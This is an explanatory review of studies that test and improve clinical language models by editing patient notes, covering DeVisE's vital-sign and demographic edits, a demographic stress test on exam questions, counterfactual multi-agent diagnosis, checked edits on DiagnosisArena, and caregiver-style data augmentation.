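Vital signs are easier to judge, because doctors broadly agree on which values are dangerous. Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025), in *DeVisE*, used this to test eight language models on intensive-care patients, and revised the paper in February 2026. Their test has four steps:

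1. Take 1,001 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV and keep only what doctors knew on admission.
2. Make a short template version of each note that lists the patient's age, gender, ethnicity and vital signs and nothing else.
3. Change one fact at a time. For most vital signs, draw five values from each of five ranges, from very low to very high.
4. Ask the model whether the patient will die, and compare its probabilities before and after the edit.

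This produced 166,731 edits, or about 167 per patient. A language model (Llama 3.3 70B) found the vital signs in the original notes. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues then used a line-by-line file comparison to confirm that each edit changed only the intended value, and people reviewed anything unusual. The manual checks found errors in about 5% of the extracted vital signs, and the team corrected all of these errors.

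To decide which way a prediction should move, they gave normal values a severity of 0, low or high values a severity of 1, and very low or very high values a severity of 2. If an edit raises the severity, the predicted risk of death should rise, and if it lowers the severity, the risk should fall. The table shows how often an edit flipped the prediction and how often the risk moved the expected way:

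| Model | Flips, full notes | Flips, templates | Expected direction, full notes | Expected direction, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.9% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 90.1% |
| Meditron3 14B | 0.6% | 26.6% | 69.8% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 70B | 1.8% | 25.0% | 72.4% | 90.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.0% | 29.5% | 69.5% | 88.3% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 4.0% | 10.4% | 54.8% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.4% | 16.3% | 69.7% | 89.7% |
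| GPT-OSS 120B | 4.1% | 1.6% | 64.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.1% | 33.3% | 62.9% | 88.3% |
| Average | 4.4% | 21.9% | 67.1% | 87.9% |

The same kind of edit flipped five times as many predictions in the templates as in the full notes. GPT-OSS was the exception, but its accuracy scores on the templates match those of a model that predicts survival for almost everyone, which leaves few predictions to flip. None of the models predicted well. Given the full notes, Phi-4 was right about only 28% of the patients, so it must have predicted death for most of them, although only 7% died.

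The expected directions are also questionable. The severity scale rates a systolic blood pressure (the first of the two numbers) of 130 as worse than one of 95, but in intensive care a doctor might well prefer 130. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that very low and very high values count as equally severe even though their effects on patients may differ.

### Why edits matter less in full notes

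The gap may exist because the rest of the note rightly outweighs a single vital sign. In one note printed in the paper, the edit raises a woman's heart rate from 94 to 120. She also has stage IV lung cancer, a previous heart attack and shortness of breath, so the change should alter a doctor's estimate only slightly. The template describes her only as a 67-year-old white woman with a few vital signs, so a heart rate of 120 stands out.

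The accuracy figures support this explanation. When patients who died and patients who survived count equally, the models were right 69% of the time with the full notes and 58% with the templates, where guessing would give 50%. The full notes evidently contained useful information that the templates lacked. (The models' ordinary accuracy was higher with the templates, but 93% of the patients survived, so a model can raise it just by predicting death less often.)

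However, this can't fully explain why a third of the edits in full notes moved the predicted risk the wrong way. A model that gave heart rate a small but sensible weight would still raise the risk a little when the heart rate became dangerous. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that other information dilutes the vital signs, so the models may give too little weight to important changes. Some of the movement may also be close to random, since Llama 3.3's predictions changed a lot even when the new value was no more or less severe than the old one.

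The models' predictions still reflected the numbers to some degree. Averaged over many patients, the changes in predictions followed the order of severity about as consistently in full notes as in templates. More severe edits also raised perplexity more in both.

The edited notes may also contradict themselves. If the text says that a patient arrived in shock and an edit gives her a normal blood pressure, a model could reasonably give the text more weight than the number. The automatic check couldn't catch this because it was designed to confirm that nothing else in the note had changed. One could test how much contradictions matter by also changing every statement that depends on the vital sign and seeing whether the effect grows.

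Some contradictions appear in both versions, so they can't explain the gap. For example, "very low" systolic pressures ranged from 1 to 70, but the patients' diastolic pressure averaged 71. Many of these edits must therefore have put systolic pressure below diastolic, which is impossible.

Whatever their cause, these results suggest that changing one value would rarely flip the prediction of these models when they have the full note, although a new blood pressure alone was enough in the invented example of the pneumonia patient. A search that may change only one or two facts will mostly succeed for patients whose risk was already near the cut-off. For other patients, a search has to change several facts at once, or it may find an unrelated word that happens to move the prediction more.

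An explanation based on a short summary of the note can't replace one based on the full note, because the same model can respond very differently to the same value in each. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may use vital signs better.

### Demographic edits in language models

Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues also edited age, gender and ethnicity, and reported how this changed the predicted length of stay in intensive care. The models predicted one of four bands, from under 39 hours to over 112. Age had the largest effect, and predicted stays were longer for older patients. Gender and ethnicity changed the average prediction only slightly, but in the most sensitive cases up to 23% of the edits moved a patient into a different band. A small shift is enough to do this when a patient is near the edge of a band.

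Where the differences were statistically significant, most models predicted shorter stays for women and for White, Asian and Pacific patients, and longer stays for Black patients. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues note that this matches known disparities in health care. The edits show that ethnicity affects the models' predictions, but not whether the models learned this from real differences in hospital stays or from something else in their training data.

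The 2026 study *Beyond Accuracy* tested demographic bias and how well six models could write valid edits to medical exam questions. Of the 672 invalid edits the models wrote, 385 were plausible but left the answer unchanged, and 175 changed too much of the case.

For the demographic test, a program added an opening such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to the start of the same 150 questions. The six openings combined two sexes with three ethnicities. Of the 5,400 resulting answers, 1,097 (20.3%) differed from the model's answer without an opening. MedGemma 27B had the lowest rate of change (16.0%) and OpenBioLLM 8B the highest (59.3%). The six models' rates average 36%, so they must be calculated on a different basis from the overall 20.3%.

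These results don't cleanly measure how much race and sex matter to the models, and *Beyond Accuracy* itself describes the openings as a stress test, not a clean causal intervention. The opening usually gave the patient's age as 45, whatever the question said. One case began with a 45-year-old white male who "presents with a 25-year-old woman", and MedGemma changed its answer for four of the six openings. The models also answered with some randomness, so some answers would have changed anyway. The study includes ten runs of each original question but doesn't report how often the answers differed between those runs.

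### Editing groups of findings

Because notes often contain redundant evidence, You, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning*, had language models edit groups of findings and use the results to improve their own diagnoses:

1. The model reads a case, proposes three possible diagnoses and chooses which medical specialists it will play.
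2. For each diagnosis, each "specialist" marks the group of findings that supports it.
3. The specialist negates, removes, replaces, weakens or intensifies these findings, or occasionally inserts a new one, and leaves the rest of the case alone.
4. The model diagnoses the edited case, and the specialists receive the edits that had the largest effects.
5. They discuss the case until three-quarters of them agree. If they don't agree within a set number of rounds, a "judge" decides.

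The edits are partly preset and partly the result of a search. The model chooses the findings for medical reasons, but the system then favors the edits that shift the diagnosis most. It measures the shift with the Counterfactual Probability Gap:

gap = |P(d | C) − P(d′ | C′)|

Here C is the original case, C′ is the edited case, and d and d′ are the model's diagnoses for them. This measure can miss a complete change of diagnosis. For example, if an edit changes the model's diagnosis from appendicitis at 80% to gallstones at 80%, the gap is zero. When selecting edits, You et al. therefore also score how different the two diagnoses are in meaning.

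They tested the system with seven models on 260 cases from three datasets. It had the highest average accuracy with every model, but the gains varied widely. Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, it raised accuracy by 13.2 percentage points, to 39.0%, for Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 2.2 points for m1, a small medical model. The best model, GPT-5 mini (2025), reached 62.1%.

In a test on 30 cases, Llama's accuracy was 43.3% with the full system and 23.3% without the edits. The difference is six cases, so the true effect of the edits could be much smaller or larger. Two physicians, both co-authors of the paper, compared 12 pairs of written explanations. They trusted the system's version more in 66.7% of their judgments and the version from ordinary prompting more in 16.7%.

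When Llama's diagnosis stayed the same after an edit, its confidence fell in 79% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset. The findings it had marked therefore usually supported its diagnosis. Editing randomly chosen findings as well would have shown how much better than chance it was at picking supporting findings.

The system keeps only edits with a text similarity to the original of at least 0.80. This threshold keeps edits small, but it doesn't ensure that the edited case makes medical sense. It could also exclude medically consistent edits. For instance, an editor had to rewrite about half of the invented heart attack note to make it describe harmless chest pain.

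### Checked edits on DiagnosisArena

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, set stricter rules for editing cases from DiagnosisArena, a set of multiple-choice questions about diagnoses. Each edit adds, deletes or replaces one piece of evidence. A program checks that the text being changed appears exactly once in the relevant section, that the answer options stay the same and that the new text doesn't reveal the diagnosis. If other passages repeat the original fact or would conflict with the edit, the editor may change them too, which addresses the kind of contradiction that DeVisE's edits can create.

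The system has three parts, all based on the same language model. A Solver answers the question, a Proposer suggests an edit and explains what it would mean for the diagnosis, and a Verifier checks the suggestion against medical references. The Solver then reads guidance based on the edit and answers the original question again. Han and colleagues trained only the Proposer. People designed its training examples, and experts, with help from Claude Opus 4.6, checked that the examples made medical sense and didn't contain contradictions.

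With Qwen2.5 7B (2024), the Solver alone answered 48 of 138 test questions correctly (34.8%). With guidance from three separately trained Proposers, it answered 84, 87 and 81 correctly, an average of 60.9%. In each run, the guidance corrected 34 to 41 wrong answers and made at most two right answers wrong.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from the edits. Han and colleagues trained the Proposer on 533 questions from the same benchmark, partly to predict the correct answer. Its guidance may therefore have conveyed what it had learned about diagnosis, with or without an edit. Guidance from the same Proposer without edits would be a useful comparison.

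An edit that changes the prediction isn't necessarily useful. In an earlier version of the system, which predicted deaths in hospital, guidance about raising one survivor's diastolic blood pressure from 52 to 70 lowered the predicted risk of death from 64% to 15%, correcting the prediction. For another survivor, guidance about raising it from 49 to 60 increased the predicted risk from 3% to 59%, making a correct prediction wrong.

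### Notes as another caregiver would have written them

Edited notes can also serve as training data. Hospitals often send patients with certain conditions to particular doctors and nurses, so a classifier may learn to recognize a caregiver's writing style instead of the disease. This shortcut stops working at another hospital. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) tried to remove it by training classifiers on versions of each note as different caregivers might have written it. Every version has the same correct label, so style no longer helps to predict it.

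A language model asked to rewrite a clinical note in another caregiver's style can introduce false facts. If a doctor mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it, the model may reproduce the readings as part of the doctor's style and invent a reading for someone else's patient. Feder and colleagues therefore matched patients with similar medication and laboratory results before estimating how another caregiver would have written the note.

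For their main clinical results, they changed the notes' numerical representations and not their words. Suppose patients i and j are similar and had the same caregiver at first, but caregiver c wrote j's discharge summary. The estimated representation of i's summary, had c written it, is

xᵢ(c) = earlier noteᵢ + (summaryⱼ − earlier noteⱼ)

The part in brackets is how j's representation changed between the two notes. The formula assumes that c would have changed i's representation in the same way. It also counts any real change in j's condition as part of the caregiver's effect, unless the matching accounts for it.

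Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on MIMIC-III to find medical conditions in notes and tested them on a separate dataset of hospital notes. Compared with ordinary training, their method raised precision (the share of reported conditions that were correct) by more than 7 percentage points and recall (the share of actual conditions found) by more than 8. It didn't improve results on MIMIC-III itself, as one would expect if the original classifier used a shortcut that worked there. Asking a language model for additional notes, without matching patients, helped less on the separate dataset than any other method tested.

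In a test on restaurant reviews, a language model rewrote the actual text. In the training data, whether a review mentioned the food was a shortcut for predicting its rating. On reviews where the shortcut no longer worked, rewriting the reviews with matched examples raised accuracy from 64% to 75%, while adding unmatched reviews lowered it to 62%.
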